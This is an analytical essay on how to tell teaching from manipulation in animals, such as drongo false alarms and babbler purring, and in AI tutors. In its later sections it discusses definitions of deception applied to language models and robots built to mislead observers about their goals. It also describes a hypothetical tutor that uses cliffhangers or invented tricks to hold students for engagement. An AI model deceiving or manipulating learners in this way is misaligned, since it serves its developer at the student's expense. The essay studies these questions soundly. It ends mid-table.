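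A drongo that sees a predator approaching gives an alarm call, and the animals foraging below run for cover. When one of them finds something large to eat, the drongo may give a false alarm, then fly down and take the dropped food. Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*, asked how this deception keeps working when animals usually stop responding to an alarm that is often false.

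Flower and colleagues counted 51 types of call among drongos' false alarms. Six were the drongos' own and 45 were imitations of other species. Individual birds used between 9 and 32 types. In 688 attempted thefts, drongos that could imitate a species' alarm did so more often when stealing from that species than from others.

The researchers tested whether imitation helps by giving 20 babblers a food item each and playing them recordings of drongos, 20 minutes apart. The babblers took longer to resume feeding after an imitated alarm than after a drongo's own alarm. It made no difference whether the drongo was imitating a babbler or a starling, so the experiment does not explain why drongos match the call to the victim.

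In a second experiment, another 22 babblers heard three alarms in a row. Their response faded when all three were the same type, but when the third was a different type, they responded to it as strongly as before.

Wild drongos appear to take advantage of this. In 151 cases where a drongo tried again to rob the same target, it changed its call about three-quarters of the time. It was more likely to change its call after a failed attempt, and doing so was then more likely to succeed than repeating the call. The evidence for these last two findings is weaker than for the playback results, since both only just reached statistical significance.

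The drongo therefore adjusts its behaviour to its victim's response. Franks and Richardson had proposed feedback in both directions as a mark of true teaching, but a thief can use feedback too. This flexibility does not prove that the drongo understands what the babbler believes. Flower and colleagues note that some researchers treat such tactics as evidence that an animal can attribute mental states, but warn that different species may produce similar behaviour by different mechanisms. A drongo could be following a rule as simple as "if that call failed, try another".

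### What the drongo pays

Individual false alarms are easy to classify. The drongo calls because a victim has food, and the drongo gets that food within seconds, so the call fails the cost clause of the definition of teaching. The victim loses the food, so the call is manipulation in the narrow sense.

The honest part of the drongo's behaviour is harder to classify. While it waits above a group, it gives a soft "twank" every four or five seconds, which tells the babblers that a lookout is present. It also mobs birds of prey, and it gives more alarms about ground predators when it is with babblers than when it is alone, even though these predators rarely threaten it. These activities take time, probably involve some energy and risk, and bring the drongo no immediate food. Neither Flower and colleagues nor Radford, Bell and colleagues (*Singing for Your Supper*, 2010) measured the time, energy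 or risk involved.

Radford and colleagues measured what the babblers gain. They compared the babblers' foraging in the two minutes before and after a drongo took up its perch, and in a separate experiment they played recorded twanks to eight groups. In both cases the babblers looked up less often, spread out more, ventured further into the open and caught more food. The babblers responded less strongly than they do to a lookout of their own species.

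This help may have begun as exploitation. Babblers that feed in the open and find more prey give a drongo more to steal, so Radford and colleagues suggest that the twank evolved to manipulate them. *Interspecific signalling between mutualists* (Baigrie, Thompson and Flower, 2014) reports a similar pattern with weavers, small birds that drongos also follow. When weavers fled from a false alarm, drongos gave the lookout call as an "all clear", and the weavers returned to foraging sooner. This reduced the weavers' losses and gave the drongos another chance to steal from them.

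A little arithmetic shows why a victim might put up with this. Let p be the probability that an alarm is true, D the average loss from ignoring a real predator, and c the food and time lost by fleeing. Fleeing is the better policy whenever

pD > c

If ignoring a true alarm does a babbler a thousand times as much harm as fleeing, it should still flee when only one alarm in 500 is true. False alarms work because enough alarms are true to make fleeing worthwhile. Repeating one false call makes that call less reliable, but the caller can avoid this by changing to another call.

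D also varies with the victim's circumstances. Ridley and Raihani (2007), in *Facultative response to a kleptoparasite by the cooperatively breeding pied babbler*, compared babbler groups of different sizes. Small groups had few birds to spare as lookouts. When a drongo was present, they posted fewer lookouts of their own and responded strongly to its alarms. Large groups posted more lookouts, chased the drongo away and rarely responded to its alarms, so it stole less from them. A babbler with many companions can expect one of them to warn it, so it risks less by ignoring a drongo.

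The drongo may therefore be a net benefit to a small group and a nuisance to a large one, even if it behaves identically towards both, so biologists describe the relationship differently. *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species*, a recent review, treats it as an exchange of food for vigilance. Radford and colleagues think it may be a parasitism that is becoming a mutualism, but say that nobody has enough data on the payoffs to be sure.

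The engagement tutor raises the same difficulty. Its good hints resemble the true alarms because they help the student and also make the student more likely to respond to the cliffhanger at dinner time. The student loses from that one message but might still gain from the tutor over a school year. Whether they do could depend on whether they have other help.

### Loud signals and quiet ones

If conflicts of interest leave traces in the signals themselves, an observer might detect manipulation without working out what each animal gains or loses. Krebs and Dawkins predicted in 1984 that where a sender gains at the receiver's expense, selection favours receivers that resist and then senders that overcome the resistance. This arms race should produce signals that are increasingly loud and repetitive and take more energy to make. A dog, for example, comes to growl, bristle and stare as well as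 bare its teeth. Where both sides gain, the receiver is eager to respond, so selection should favour signals that take as little energy as possible while remaining detectable. Krebs and Dawkins called these "conspiratorial whispers". Noble adds that biologists may have studied too many conspicuous signals, such as the roaring of stags, and too few whispers, because whispers are hard to notice.

There is good evidence of resistance to manipulation. Siberian jays, which live in territorial groups, sometimes give false warnings in a neighbour's territory to get at food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warnings to resident breeders. The breeders fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their own group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. The jays discriminate between callers rather than requiring louder warnings.

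The prediction about loudness has been less successful. Hurd gives two kinds of counterexample. Poisonous animals advertise themselves with conspicuous colours, although both they and their predators benefit if the predator stays away. Fighting animals seem to have completely opposed interests, yet they often use threat displays that take little effort and have a meaning set by convention. Hurd suggests that their interests overlap more than they seem to, because each would rather win without a fight that could injure both. The drongo also fits the prediction poorly. It responds to resistance by changing its call, and its lookout call is both quiet and repetitive.

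Noble tested the argument with a formal model. Chance decides whether the sender has something to signal about, such as food, and only the sender knows. Signalling costs the sender C_S, and responding costs the receiver C_R. If there is food and the receiver responds, the sender's fitness changes by P_S and the receiver's by P_R. *Co-operative and competitive signalling*, an earlier and longer account of the same models, derives the conditions under which honest signalling is stable:

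P_S > C_S > 0 and P_R > C_R > 0

A sender that has found food will signal only if it gains more from the response than it loses by signalling, and a receiver will respond only if it gains more than it loses by responding. Because signalling and responding both involve some loss, a sender without food does better to stay silent, and a receiver that hears nothing does better to stay put. Honest signalling therefore requires both sender and receiver to benefit overall.

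Noble then simulated populations of 100 individuals over 500 generations and let the cost of signals evolve. Lasting communication appeared only where both parties gained, so there was no arms race of the kind Krebs and Dawkins described. Costly signals did evolve, but under different conditions from those predicted. Signals were most costly when the sender stood to gain a great deal and the receiver only just broke even, and their cost fell as the receiver's payoff rose. In this model, a costly signal therefore indicates a reluctant receiver, which may still be gaining slightly.

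Two changes to the model did allow senders to exploit receivers. In one, receivers had another reason to respond readily, such as using the same senses to find food. In the other, receivers evolved ten times more slowly than senders. In both cases signalling spread even though it harmed receivers, and only in these cases did the signals that most reduced the senders' own fitness appear, as Krebs and Dawkins had expected. They had never claimed that such signalling would be stable, so the first set of results is weaker evidence against them than it might seem.

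The slow receiver is the more relevant of the two for AI tutors. Developers can retrain or reinstruct a chat model many times a year, while the habits that lead people to trust a patient, encouraging voice presumably change much more slowly. But loudness would be a poor warning sign, because a language model needs no more computation to produce a sentence that keeps a student at the screen than one that lets the student leave.

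### Whether signals carry information

Dawkins and Krebs also claimed in 1978 that "it is probably better to abandon the concept of information transfer altogether". Some biologists still agree. Owren, Rendall and Ryan argued in 2010 that nobody has defined information well enough for the term to be useful, and that describing a sender as "encoding" information already assumes cooperation. They preferred to say that signals influence receivers, for example through abrupt, harsh sounds that act directly on the nervous system.

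Seyfarth, Cheney and colleagues (2010), in *The central importance of information in studies of animal communication*, replied that receivers are not so easy to manipulate. Primate infants cry to be nursed, and the crying is unpleasant to hear, but mothers eventually stop responding and wean them. Seyfarth and colleagues also repeated an objection from William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki. If a signal were of no use to receivers on average, selection would favour receivers that ignored it, and senders would have no reason to keep producing it.

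Their strongest evidence comes from Diana monkeys, which have different alarms for leopards and eagles. A monkey that hears a leopard growl normally gives the leopard alarm. It doesn't if another Diana monkey has just given the leopard alarm from the same place, but it still does if the earlier alarm was for an eagle. The growl and the leopard alarm sound nothing alike, so the monkey must retain something about leopards from the alarm and not merely be startled by it.

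Such experiments show that receivers obtain information, but not that senders call in order to provide it. The 1978 chapter mainly disputed the claim about senders, so the two positions are less opposed than they seem. Billings and Blumstein adopt a definition in which a signal evolved because of its effect on others and works because it transfers information that receivers can use. A drongo's false alarm deceives babblers only because drongo alarms are usually informative. The learning clause also relies on some notion of information.

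### Functional deception

Searcy and Nowicki also defined deception without reference to intention in their 2005 book *The Evolution of Animal Communication*. In Hurd's paraphrase, a signal is deceptive if it elicits a response that benefits the sender and that would have been appropriate for the receiver if the sender's state, or the situation the sender is aware of, had been different. Biologists call this functional deception. The drongo's false alarm meets the definition because the babbler's flight benefits the drongo and would have been the right response to a hawk.

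Hurd reports an objection from biologists who would call such signals ambiguous instead. If half of a sentry's alarms are false and the flock's responses evolved under those odds, the birds are gambling and aren't exactly being fooled. Hurd compares them to shopkeepers in a city where 5% of $20 bills are counterfeit, who accept every bill but value it at $19. This is a fair description of the overall policy, but an individual that gives up its food to a drongo's false alarm has still lost that food, and a definition that applies to single signals can count the alarm as deception.

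In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind adopted Searcy and Nowicki's definition so that they could discuss deception by language models without first settling whether the models have intentions.

Later work is divided on whether deception requires intention. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) stays close to the functional approach and defines deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward and colleagues, 2023) says that an agent deceives when it intentionally causes another to believe something false that the agent itself does not believe, but defines intention in a way that researchers can test through behaviour.

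The biological definition requires the sender to benefit, which is hard to apply to a language model because it has no fitness. Higher reward in training or more revenue for the developer could replace fitness, but the verdict may depend on which is used. The requirement also excludes some ordinary lies. If a human tutor invents an exam to make a lazy pupil revise, the pupil responds in a way that a real exam would have justified, but the lie is not functional deception if the tutor gains nothing from it.

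The engagement tutor may fall outside the definition for a different reason. If it promises a little-known trick to the algebra problem and there is none, the promise is functionally deceptive, provided that the tutor or its developer benefits when the student stays. If the trick exists and the tutor explains it, the student has responded to a true statement. The student may still have lost more by missing dinner than the trick was worth, and that would be manipulation in the narrow sense without deception.

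## Why paying a cost does not prove that one is teaching

A demonstrator that visibly loses time, food or money is not necessarily a teacher, although the cost clause seems to offer a quick way to tell teachers from manipulators. A manipulator profits by changing what another individual does, whereas a teacher loses something by doing so, or at least gains nothing at the time. People often judge each other by who gains and who loses. Most of us would trust a colleague who stays late to explain a pension scheme more than a salesman who earns a commission on it.

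Both premises are true, but they refer to different periods. A manipulator can benefit at any time, while the cost clause covers only the time of the lesson, so a teacher can still recover its losses later. A teacher and a patient manipulator can therefore have the same losses and gains. Each might lose 3 units of food this week and gain 5 next month, and an observer who watched them only this week could not tell them apart.

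A poacher can meet all three clauses of the teaching criterion while preparing to shoot the birds he feeds. Every evening for two weeks, he scatters grain in a woodland clearing, and he does this only where the pheasants do not yet know the clearing. He pays for the grain and shoots nothing, and the birds learn where to find food sooner than they would have alone. On the fifteenth evening he brings a gun. He bought the grain in order to poach, so its cost does not show that he was teaching.

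A cost is still some evidence of teaching, because it rules out manipulators that benefit immediately, such as the drongo that takes a babbler's food seconds after a false alarm. The evidence is weaker when a larger share of manipulators bear a cost before they benefit. If every teacher in some setting bears a cost and half of the manipulators do too, observing a cost doubles the odds that the demonstrator is a teacher. If nine in ten manipulators do, it raises the odds by only a ninth.

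### Parents who teach and parents who mould

In *Parent-Offspring Conflict* (1974), the biologist Robert Trivers described how a parent can be a patient manipulator of this kind. He argued that natural selection should often cause conflict between parents and offspring over how generously the offspring treat their siblings. Parents would try to shape their young's behaviour to serve the parents' own fitness, and the young would resist some of this "molding". Trivers contrasted "molding" with teaching, which he expected the young to recognise as in their own interest.

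The disagreement follows from Hamilton's rule. Suppose that a child can help its full sibling at a cost to itself of C = 2, and that the sibling gains B = 3. The parent is equally related to both children, so it favours the help whenever B exceeds C, as it does here. The child is twice as closely related to itself as to its sibling, so it favours the help only when B exceeds 2C, and 3 is less than 4. The effects on each one's inclusive fitness are:

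Parent: ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = +0.5

Child: ½ × 3 − 2 = −0.5

Full siblings and their parents disagree in this way whenever B lies between C and 2C. If the children have different fathers, the child's threshold rises to 4C while the mother's stays at C, so mother and child disagree over a wider range of B.

Now suppose that the parent spends time instilling the habit of helping, by praising the child for sharing and scolding it for refusing, at a cost to itself of 0.2. The parent does this only because the child does not yet have the habit, and it gets nothing back until the child starts to help. The child learns to share, and to do it competently, earlier than it otherwise would. All three clauses hold, and Caro and Hauser's definition expressly counts encouragement and punishment as ways of teaching. Yet the parent has a net gain of 0.3 and the child a net loss of 0.5.

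If the sibling gained 5 instead of 3, the child would end up 0.5 ahead, and the same praise and scolding would be teaching by Trivers's standard. A field worker would record the same behaviour, cost and learning in both cases. The cases differ in how sharing later affects the child.

The learning clause could be read to exclude a habit of sharing, because it is neither knowledge nor a skill, but that reading would exclude much of what Caro and Hauser called coaching. A parent can also mould a child by teaching it real skills, for instance by showing an older child how to feed the baby so that that child will take over the work.

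Trivers also predicted that parents would overstate their role as teachers, because offspring resist a lesson less when they believe it is for their own good. A demonstrator's claim to be teaching is therefore weak evidence that it is, even if the demonstrator can have intentions and report them.

Resistance may also raise the cost. A child that gains nothing from sharing will probably need more praise and scolding than one that benefits, so moulding may cost a parent more than teaching. Noble's simulations of signalling produced a similar pattern, in which signals cost most when the receiver had least to gain. However, Trivers's inequality shows only that selection could favour costly moulding, not how often parents do it, and human parents have many motives besides fitness.

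### What pied babblers do with a trained response

Pied babblers provide a real example of a lesson whose value to the pupil depends on how the teacher uses it later. Adults bringing food to nestlings often flutter their wings and purr. *Purring birds teach their chicks to beg*, by Milius, describes how Nichola Raihani and Amanda Ridley tested whether this was teaching. They played extra purrs at mealtimes near some very young broods, whose adults were only starting to purr, and played purrs to other broods when no food was in sight. After two days, the mealtime broods were ahead of their age group in begging at the sound of a purr, while the other broods hardly responded. The mealtime chicks had evidently learned to associate the call with food.

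Adults purred only when chicks were present, and the researchers found no benefit to the adults. Milius reports that the adults that purred most often also tended to lose weight before the chicks left the nest. This does not prove that purring caused the loss, since those birds may also have worked hardest at finding food. But the cost clause requires only that the adults gain nothing immediately.

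Raihani and Ridley (2007), in *Adult vocalizations during provisioning*, report that after the young leave the nest, adults also purr when they have no food to offer, for example to lead fledglings away from predators. Fledglings responded in the same way to recordings of purrs made with and without food, which suggests that they expected food each time. Those that came to an adult without food got nothing to eat, but they still benefited from coming.

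Later still, adults use the purr to share food with fledglings that already feed themselves but are still poor at finding food. Radford and Ridley (2006), in *Recruitment Calling*, watched 48 adults in 12 groups. An adult foraging alone was most likely to purr when its group included such fledglings, and it purred only where food was abundant and easy to divide. They also gave each of ten dominant males half a boiled egg yolk, once crumbled and once in a single piece. Eight purred over the crumbs and two over the single piece.

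Fledglings that answered the call found food faster than they had in their previous patches. Adults that answered were more likely to meet aggression from the caller. Callers that were joined by another bird fed as fast as before but left the patch after about 99 seconds on average, compared with 140 seconds for callers that were not joined. Radford and Ridley infer that two birds empty a patch sooner than one. They suggest that callers recover this loss in the long run, because the fledglings are often relatives and a larger group may be safer. Fledglings that develop faster may also free the adults to breed again sooner.

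A babbler chick that has learned to come when it hears a purr can be led to a termite nest or into danger. If adults purred to bring fledglings to the exposed edge of the group, where a hawk would probably take a fledgling before an adult, the lessons in the nest would be exactly the same. The adults would still lose weight and the playback experiment would still show that the chicks had learned, so the purring would still meet the criterion for teaching.

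Selection would probably prevent this from lasting, because fledglings that answered the call would die more often and the adults would lose their own relatives. This argument explains why real babblers are unlikely to abuse the purr, but it doesn't show how an observer could detect abuse from the lesson itself. It also doesn't apply to a teacher with no stake in the pupil's survival.

Kline suggests that such calls may instead have evolved to change the behaviour of the young immediately, for instance by making them move about independently, which would reduce the work of caring for them. The chicks would still have to learn what the purr means, so the calls would meet the learning clause. But the adults would be training the response mainly for their own benefit.

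### Which kinds of teaching are easiest to abuse

Kline also argues that a pupil has to be somewhat credulous to benefit from teaching, and that this puts it at risk from "cheating" teachers, which deceive pupils for their own benefit. In her view, the risk depends on the kind of teaching.

In teaching by *social tolerance*, the teacher merely puts up with close observation. Fijian women do this when children stick their hands into the bowls during cooking. *Local enhancement* means directing a pupil's attention to something relevant. In *opportunity provisioning*, the teacher creates a chance to practise that the pupil would not otherwise have. Kline saw a Fijian man help a four-year-old nephew who wanted to fetch water from a well, although they took far longer and spilled much more water than the man would have alone. *Evaluative feedback* encourages or discourages something the pupil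 already does. *Direct active teaching* conveys general knowledge through words, gestures or demonstration.

Kline ranks these kinds of teaching both by the effort they require and by how easily a selfish teacher could abuse them.

| Kind of teaching | Effort for the teacher | Openness to abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Social tolerance | Low | Low |
| Local enhancement | Low | Low |
| Opportunity provisioning | High | Low |
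| Evaluative feedback | Low | Higher |
| Direct active teaching | High | Highest |

Practice is hard to abuse because the pupil learns from its own experience. A meerkat pup that handles a live scorpion finds out how scorpions behave, whatever the adult might prefer it to learn. With feedback, the teacher chooses which actions to encourage. With direct teaching, the pupil may receive abstract knowledge that it cannot compare with anything it has observed.

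Effort does not identify honest teachers, because in Kline's rankings opportunity provisioning and direct active teaching both take a lot of effort but are at opposite ends for abuse. Kline derived both rankings mainly by argument. She says researchers should test the effort ranking against measured costs, and points out that people often mix several kinds of teaching in one activity. The hinting tutor, for example, sets a student practice but also judges the answers, so the student's experience of success depends partly on the tutor.

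Pupils can protect themselves by considering who the teacher is. Kline cites experiments in which American four- and five-year-olds preferred their mothers' claims about objects to a stranger's. Some still did when the mother was inaccurate and the stranger accurate. Relatives have less reason to deceive than strangers, but Trivers's inequality implies that even a mother's interests differ somewhat from her child's.

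Some costs can also reassure a pupil that a teacher is honest. Before European contact, deep-sea fishermen in Hawaii kept good fishing grounds secret and might have tried to send rivals to the wrong place. Kline suggests that a learner should believe a fisherman only if he acts as though his own claim were true, for example by travelling a long way to fish at the ground he recommends, a journey that would be wasted if he were lying.

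This differs from the cost of giving a lesson. A fisherman who spends an afternoon describing a fishing ground loses the afternoon whether the ground is real or invented. Even the long journey, as Kline notes of such displays, is evidence only that the teacher believes the claim, not that the claim is true. It also doesn't show that the teacher has the learner's interests at heart.

### Showing, doing and misleading

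Mathematical models of demonstration make it possible to see why the cost of a lesson says so little about its honesty. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compare someone who simply does a task with someone who shows an observer how to do it. In their model, the observer watches the demonstrator's route and uses Bayes' rule to work out which goal the demonstrator is probably pursuing. A person doing the task tends to take an efficient route. A person showing it tends to choose a route that makes the true goal clear:

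P(route) ∝ P(goal | route)^α

The expression on the right is the observer's belief in the goal after seeing the route, raised to a power α. Suppose one route would leave the observer 90% sure of the goal and another 50% sure. A demonstrator with α = 1 would choose the clearer route 64% of the time, and one with α = 10 would choose it 99.7% of the time. Similarly, the examples 2, 18 and 202 teach "even numbers" better than 2, 2 and 2, which might lead a learner to think the concept is just the number two.

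Raising a belief to the power α is equivalent to giving its logarithm a weight of α. The 2016 formula does not include the cost of the route, but we can add the ordinary reward of the task to describe a demonstrator that cares about both:

Value of a route = task reward + w × ln(observer's belief in the target)

Here w is the weight the demonstrator gives to the observer's belief, and the target is whatever the demonstrator wants the observer to believe. Suppose that a detour loses the demonstrator 3 points and raises the observer's belief in the target from 0.5 to 0.9. With w = 10, the second term rises by 10 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.5), or about 5.9. The demonstrator gains about 2.9 points overall, so it takes the detour, as it would for any weight above about 5.1.

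The formula does not require the target belief to be true. If the demonstrator wants the observer to believe in a false goal, and the detour again loses 3 points and raises belief from 0.5 to 0.9, the result is still 2.9. The demonstrator's willingness to lose 3 points shows that it cares what the observer believes, but not whether it wants that belief to be accurate. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe this ability just as neutrally, as changing one's actions to influence what an observer comes to believe about the world.

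Roboticists have put both versions into practice. In 2013 Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa studied "legible" motion, which helps a person see early on what a robot is reaching for. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015), in *Deceptive robot motion*, then used the same kind of model of the observer to make a robot hide its goal. The observer expects the robot to move efficiently, and so doubts any goal for which the route so far would be wasteful. If the observer starts with no preference between the goals, this gives:

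P(goal | route so far) ∝ e^(−extra cost of reaching that goal by this route)

The extra cost is the cost of the route so far plus the lowest-cost way to finish it, minus the cost of the lowest-cost route from the start. A legible robot moves in a way that keeps an observer's belief in its real goal high. A deceptive robot can do the same for a decoy goal. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) creates such a decoy strategy by giving an existing method for exaggerated motion a decoy goal.

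In this model, the same movement takes more extra effort for a deceiver than for an honest demonstrator. Suppose that two bottles are each 10 units of effort away from a robot's hand. The hand swings to the left, and after it has used 6 units, the left bottle is 4.8 units away and the right bottle is 7. Reaching the left bottle this way takes 10.8 units in total, and reaching the right bottle takes 13. The formula gives the observer a belief of 0.9 that the robot wants the left bottle. A robot that does want it has used 0.8 extra units to create this belief, while a robot that wants the right bottle has used 3.

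The same is true of any movement that misleads this observer. The observer favours whichever goal the movement suits best, so a misleading movement always takes more extra effort for the real goal than it would for the decoy. Someone who treated the greater extra effort as a sign of teaching would therefore trust the misleading robot.

Experiments suggest that people show and deceive in roughly these ways. Ho and colleagues asked online participants to move through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was and earned a bonus based on how well the partner then did. Reaching the goal was enough to reveal it, but those showing it still chose the route that made the goal clearer in an average of 1.8 out of 3 relevant trials, compared with 1.05 for the others.

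In a second experiment, the grid had coloured tiles, and participants knew which colours were safe and which lost points. Those who were showing the task walked over a greater variety of safe colours and often doubled back, revisiting squares 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 for the others. A standard learning algorithm, built on the assumption that the person was simply doing the task, inferred the tiles' values better from the showing group. The two groups won similar numbers of points, so the teaching was visible only in the paths participants chose.

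Dragan and colleagues asked six novices to design deceptive paths for a simple robot on a screen. In 67% of cases, the novices exaggerated the movement towards the decoy. When viewers recruited online guessed where the robot was going, deceptive paths misled them more often than a straight path did. The researchers found the same with a real robot arm. Some of the viewers it deceived explained that its first movement "seemed like an inefficient motion" for a robot reaching for the other bottle. They had taken the apparent waste as evidence of the robot's goal, as the model predicts.

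Deception also affected how people saw the robot. Twelve people played a game in which they had to guess which bottle the robot would take and grab it first. The robot moved honestly in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards the players rated it a better adversary and trusted it less. But five of the twelve didn't think the robot had deceived them intentionally, and three of those five attributed the movement to the mechanics of the arm.

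Deception works less well when it is repeated on the same person. The decoy strategy was the most effective in a single encounter but lost this advantage over repeated ones. A robot that always points to the wrong one of two bottles reveals the right one. Dragan and colleagues calculate that its best strategy against an opponent who adapts is to lie half the time. The players could adapt because they saw which bottle the robot finally took, whereas a pupil who is taught something false may not get such a correction for years.

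### A return that comes through the learner's gain

Biologists have a better test of teaching than the cost of the lesson. They ask where the teacher's eventual benefit comes from. In *The evolution of teaching*, Thornton and Raihani expect the teacher to benefit once the pupils have learned. Kline says that researchers in this tradition typically try to show that a teacher benefits indirectly, through the pupil's improved learning.

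Taken literally, this is not strict enough, because the parent that moulds its child also has to wait until the child has learned, as does the poacher with his pheasants. But Kline also describes teaching as cooperation, in which both pupil and teacher benefit from what the pupil learns. This suggests that a demonstrator that meets the three clauses is teaching only if it benefits because the learner benefits. To apply this criterion, we can imagine that the learner learns the same thing but is no better off for it, and ask whether the demonstrator would still benefit.

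An adult meerkat would get no return if hunting did the pup no good, because the adult saves work only when the pup can feed itself. The parent in Trivers's example would still get its return even though the child who learned to share is worse off, because that return comes from the sibling's gain. The poacher would get his return as well. In the experiments on showing, the demonstrator's bonus depended on the partner's success, so the demonstrators were teaching by the repaired criterion. The deceptive robot was not, because its success in the bottle game depended on the player's mistake.

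A genetic model supports the idea that teaching can evolve in this way. Fogarty, Strimling and Laland (2011), in a paper also called *The evolution of teaching*, studied a tutor that passes information to a related pupil at a cost. Having the information multiplies an individual's fitness by w. In a simplified form of their result, teaching can spread when:

r × n × (T − S) × (wc − 1) > the costs of teaching

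Here r is the relatedness of tutor and pupil, and n is the proportion of the population that has the information. T is the probability that the pupil learns it from a teacher, and S is the probability that the pupil learns it by copying a role model who does not teach. The factor c, slightly less than 1, is the fraction of fitness the tutor keeps after spending time teaching. If the information is useless or harmful to its owner, w is at most 1, so the left side is negative and teaching cannot spread.

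Fogarty and colleagues' model does not prove that every costly lesson benefits the pupil, because they assume that the information is valuable (w > 1). The teacher benefits only through relatives that have the information. The model does not include parents that gain from one child's loss.

Fogarty and colleagues also found that teaching evolves only for a narrow range of things. It isn't worth its cost when pupils can easily learn alone or by copying, and it is rarely possible when the information is so hard to acquire that few potential teachers have it. This suggests that an observer could check whether a demonstrator continues once the learner can manage without help. A teacher that benefits only from the learner's gain has no reason to continue at that point, but a demonstrator that benefits from the learner's attention does. By this standard the engagement tutor's cliffhanger is suspicious,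 because it comes when the student wants to leave and not when the student is stuck.

The repaired criterion gives no clear answer when a demonstrator benefits in more than one way. If Kline's alternative explanation of the purr is partly right, adult babblers benefit both because fledglings find more food and because they are easier to move around. Kline accepts that a direct benefit to the teacher does not rule out teaching, because behaviour can evolve for several reasons. One could ask which benefit could maintain the behaviour by itself, but if either could, it would still be unclear whether the behaviour is teaching.

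It also leaves out how the teacher and the learner divide the gain. Suppose a craft is worth 100 units to an apprentice, and the master who taught it takes 99 of them. The master's return comes entirely through the apprentice's gain, and the apprentice is 1 unit better off. Most people would call this exploitation, even if it is also teaching.

The criterion also places no limits on the means a teacher uses. When an adult babbler purrs without food to lead a fledgling away from a predator, both benefit, but the fledgling comes because it expects to eat. A human tutor who makes up a fake exam to get a pupil to study may also succeed only if the pupil learns. The repaired criterion therefore excludes manipulation in the narrow biological sense, but not in the ethical sense.

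The test can also reject real teachers among people. A schoolteacher would receive the same salary even if learning long division did the pupils no good, and so would fail the test. Nobody pays an animal to teach, which is why biologists can usually trace its return to the pupil, its relatives or its group. When somebody else pays the teacher, we also have to ask what that person is paying for.

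## What counts as a cost, and who pays it, when the teacher is an AI

To apply the behaviour and cost clauses to an AI tutor, we first have to choose a baseline, meaning what the tutor would have done without a naive learner. A field worker can observe this in a meerkat by watching what it does with a scorpion when no pups are near, but a chat model produces nothing until somebody writes to it. We could use how the same tutor responds to an expert, how the same model responds without its tutoring instructions, or how the model responded before anyone trained it to tutor.

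### The same question from a beginner and an expert

Suppose a surveyor gives the hinting tutor the garden problem, explains that she has solved hundreds of such equations, and asks for the dimensions. If the tutor asks how she might turn the description into an equation, it is treating her the same way it treats the ninth-grader. It therefore fails the behaviour clause of the 1992 definition as worded, which requires a change in the presence of a *naive* observer. But its behaviour has changed a great deal compared with that of the same model without instructions, which would solve the problem for both the surveyor and the ninth-grader.

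In *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor*, Happe, Fuchß and colleagues (2025) describe a tutor of this kind, which they built from OpenAI's GPT-4o, without training it further, for a programming course for 14- to 16-year-olds. They labelled the solutions "do not show" in the course files and instructed the model to offer tips and guiding questions, and never to give a solution directly. The model presumably withholds solutions only because of these labels and instructions, and it would probably also withhold one from a schoolteacher who logged in to check it.

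Many AI tutors adapt little to the learner. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 88 studies of language-model tutors. Only 20 of the tutors explicitly estimated what the learner knew, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose what to do next. The review also cites evidence that tutors respond only weakly to students' errors, and that tutors told to keep to a learner's level drift away from it in long conversations. Such tutors would compare well with the uninstructed baseline but badly with the expert one.

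The expert baseline is at least easy to test. Thornton and McAuliffe needed recordings of begging calls to separate the effect of a pup's voice from that of its age. A researcher can send a model the same question hundreds of times, half the time in a beginner's words and half in an expert's, and compare the replies. Unless the product stores memories, one conversation doesn't affect the next.

The behaviour clause can also apply to an unexpected teacher. Arun, Vader and colleagues (2025), in *Chrysalis*, had computer science students use GPT-4o in two sessions, one with the model as an expert tutor and one with it as an ignorant pupil, to whom the students would explain the topic as a way of learning it. Feigning ignorance departs further from how the model would normally answer than tutoring does, and the researchers wanted it for the students' benefit. If the students learned more as a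 result, there would be a good case for counting the model as the teacher even though it played the pupil. The quiz at the end did not show clearly which session taught them more.

### Learning from a chess engine

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself, has a much clearer baseline. It chooses its moves in the same way whether a grandmaster, a beginner or nobody is watching. Players have still learned from studying its games, noticing, for example, how readily it pushes the pawns at the edges of the board. Go commentators still discuss the 37th move that another DeepMind system, AlphaGo, made in a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Neither system was teaching these players, who learned much as young rats learn from half-stripped pine cones.

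Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to turn AlphaZero's knowledge into lessons. They searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. This weaker player trained on some of these positions and then had to find the right moves in others. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped it much less. The test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then removed the 27.1% of the rest that did not distinguish AlphaZero's games clearly enough from human ones.

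Four grandmasters, holders of the highest title in chess, tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles. The published percentages work out to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it, counting an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. All four improved, by one to five puzzles each. This is only modest evidence of learning, because the new puzzles may have been easier and no comparison group tried both sets without seeing AlphaZero's continuations.

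AlphaZero supplied the knowledge, but it would have selected the same moves if no grandmaster had taken part. It was Schut and colleagues who changed their behaviour for the learners' sake, by spending time choosing positions that were novel and teachable.

### Model, product or company

With a tutoring product, we again have to ask who the demonstrator is. The *model* is the trained network. The *product* adds instructions, an interface and perhaps a memory of past conversations. The *company* trains or rents the model and sells the product. Caro and Hauser didn't need these distinctions, because an ant that slows down loses its own time. With an AI tutor, the model may give the hint while the company pays for it.

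The table lists five things that an AI tutor might lose by giving hints instead of answers.

| Possible cost | Who would bear it | How to measure it | What a loss would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
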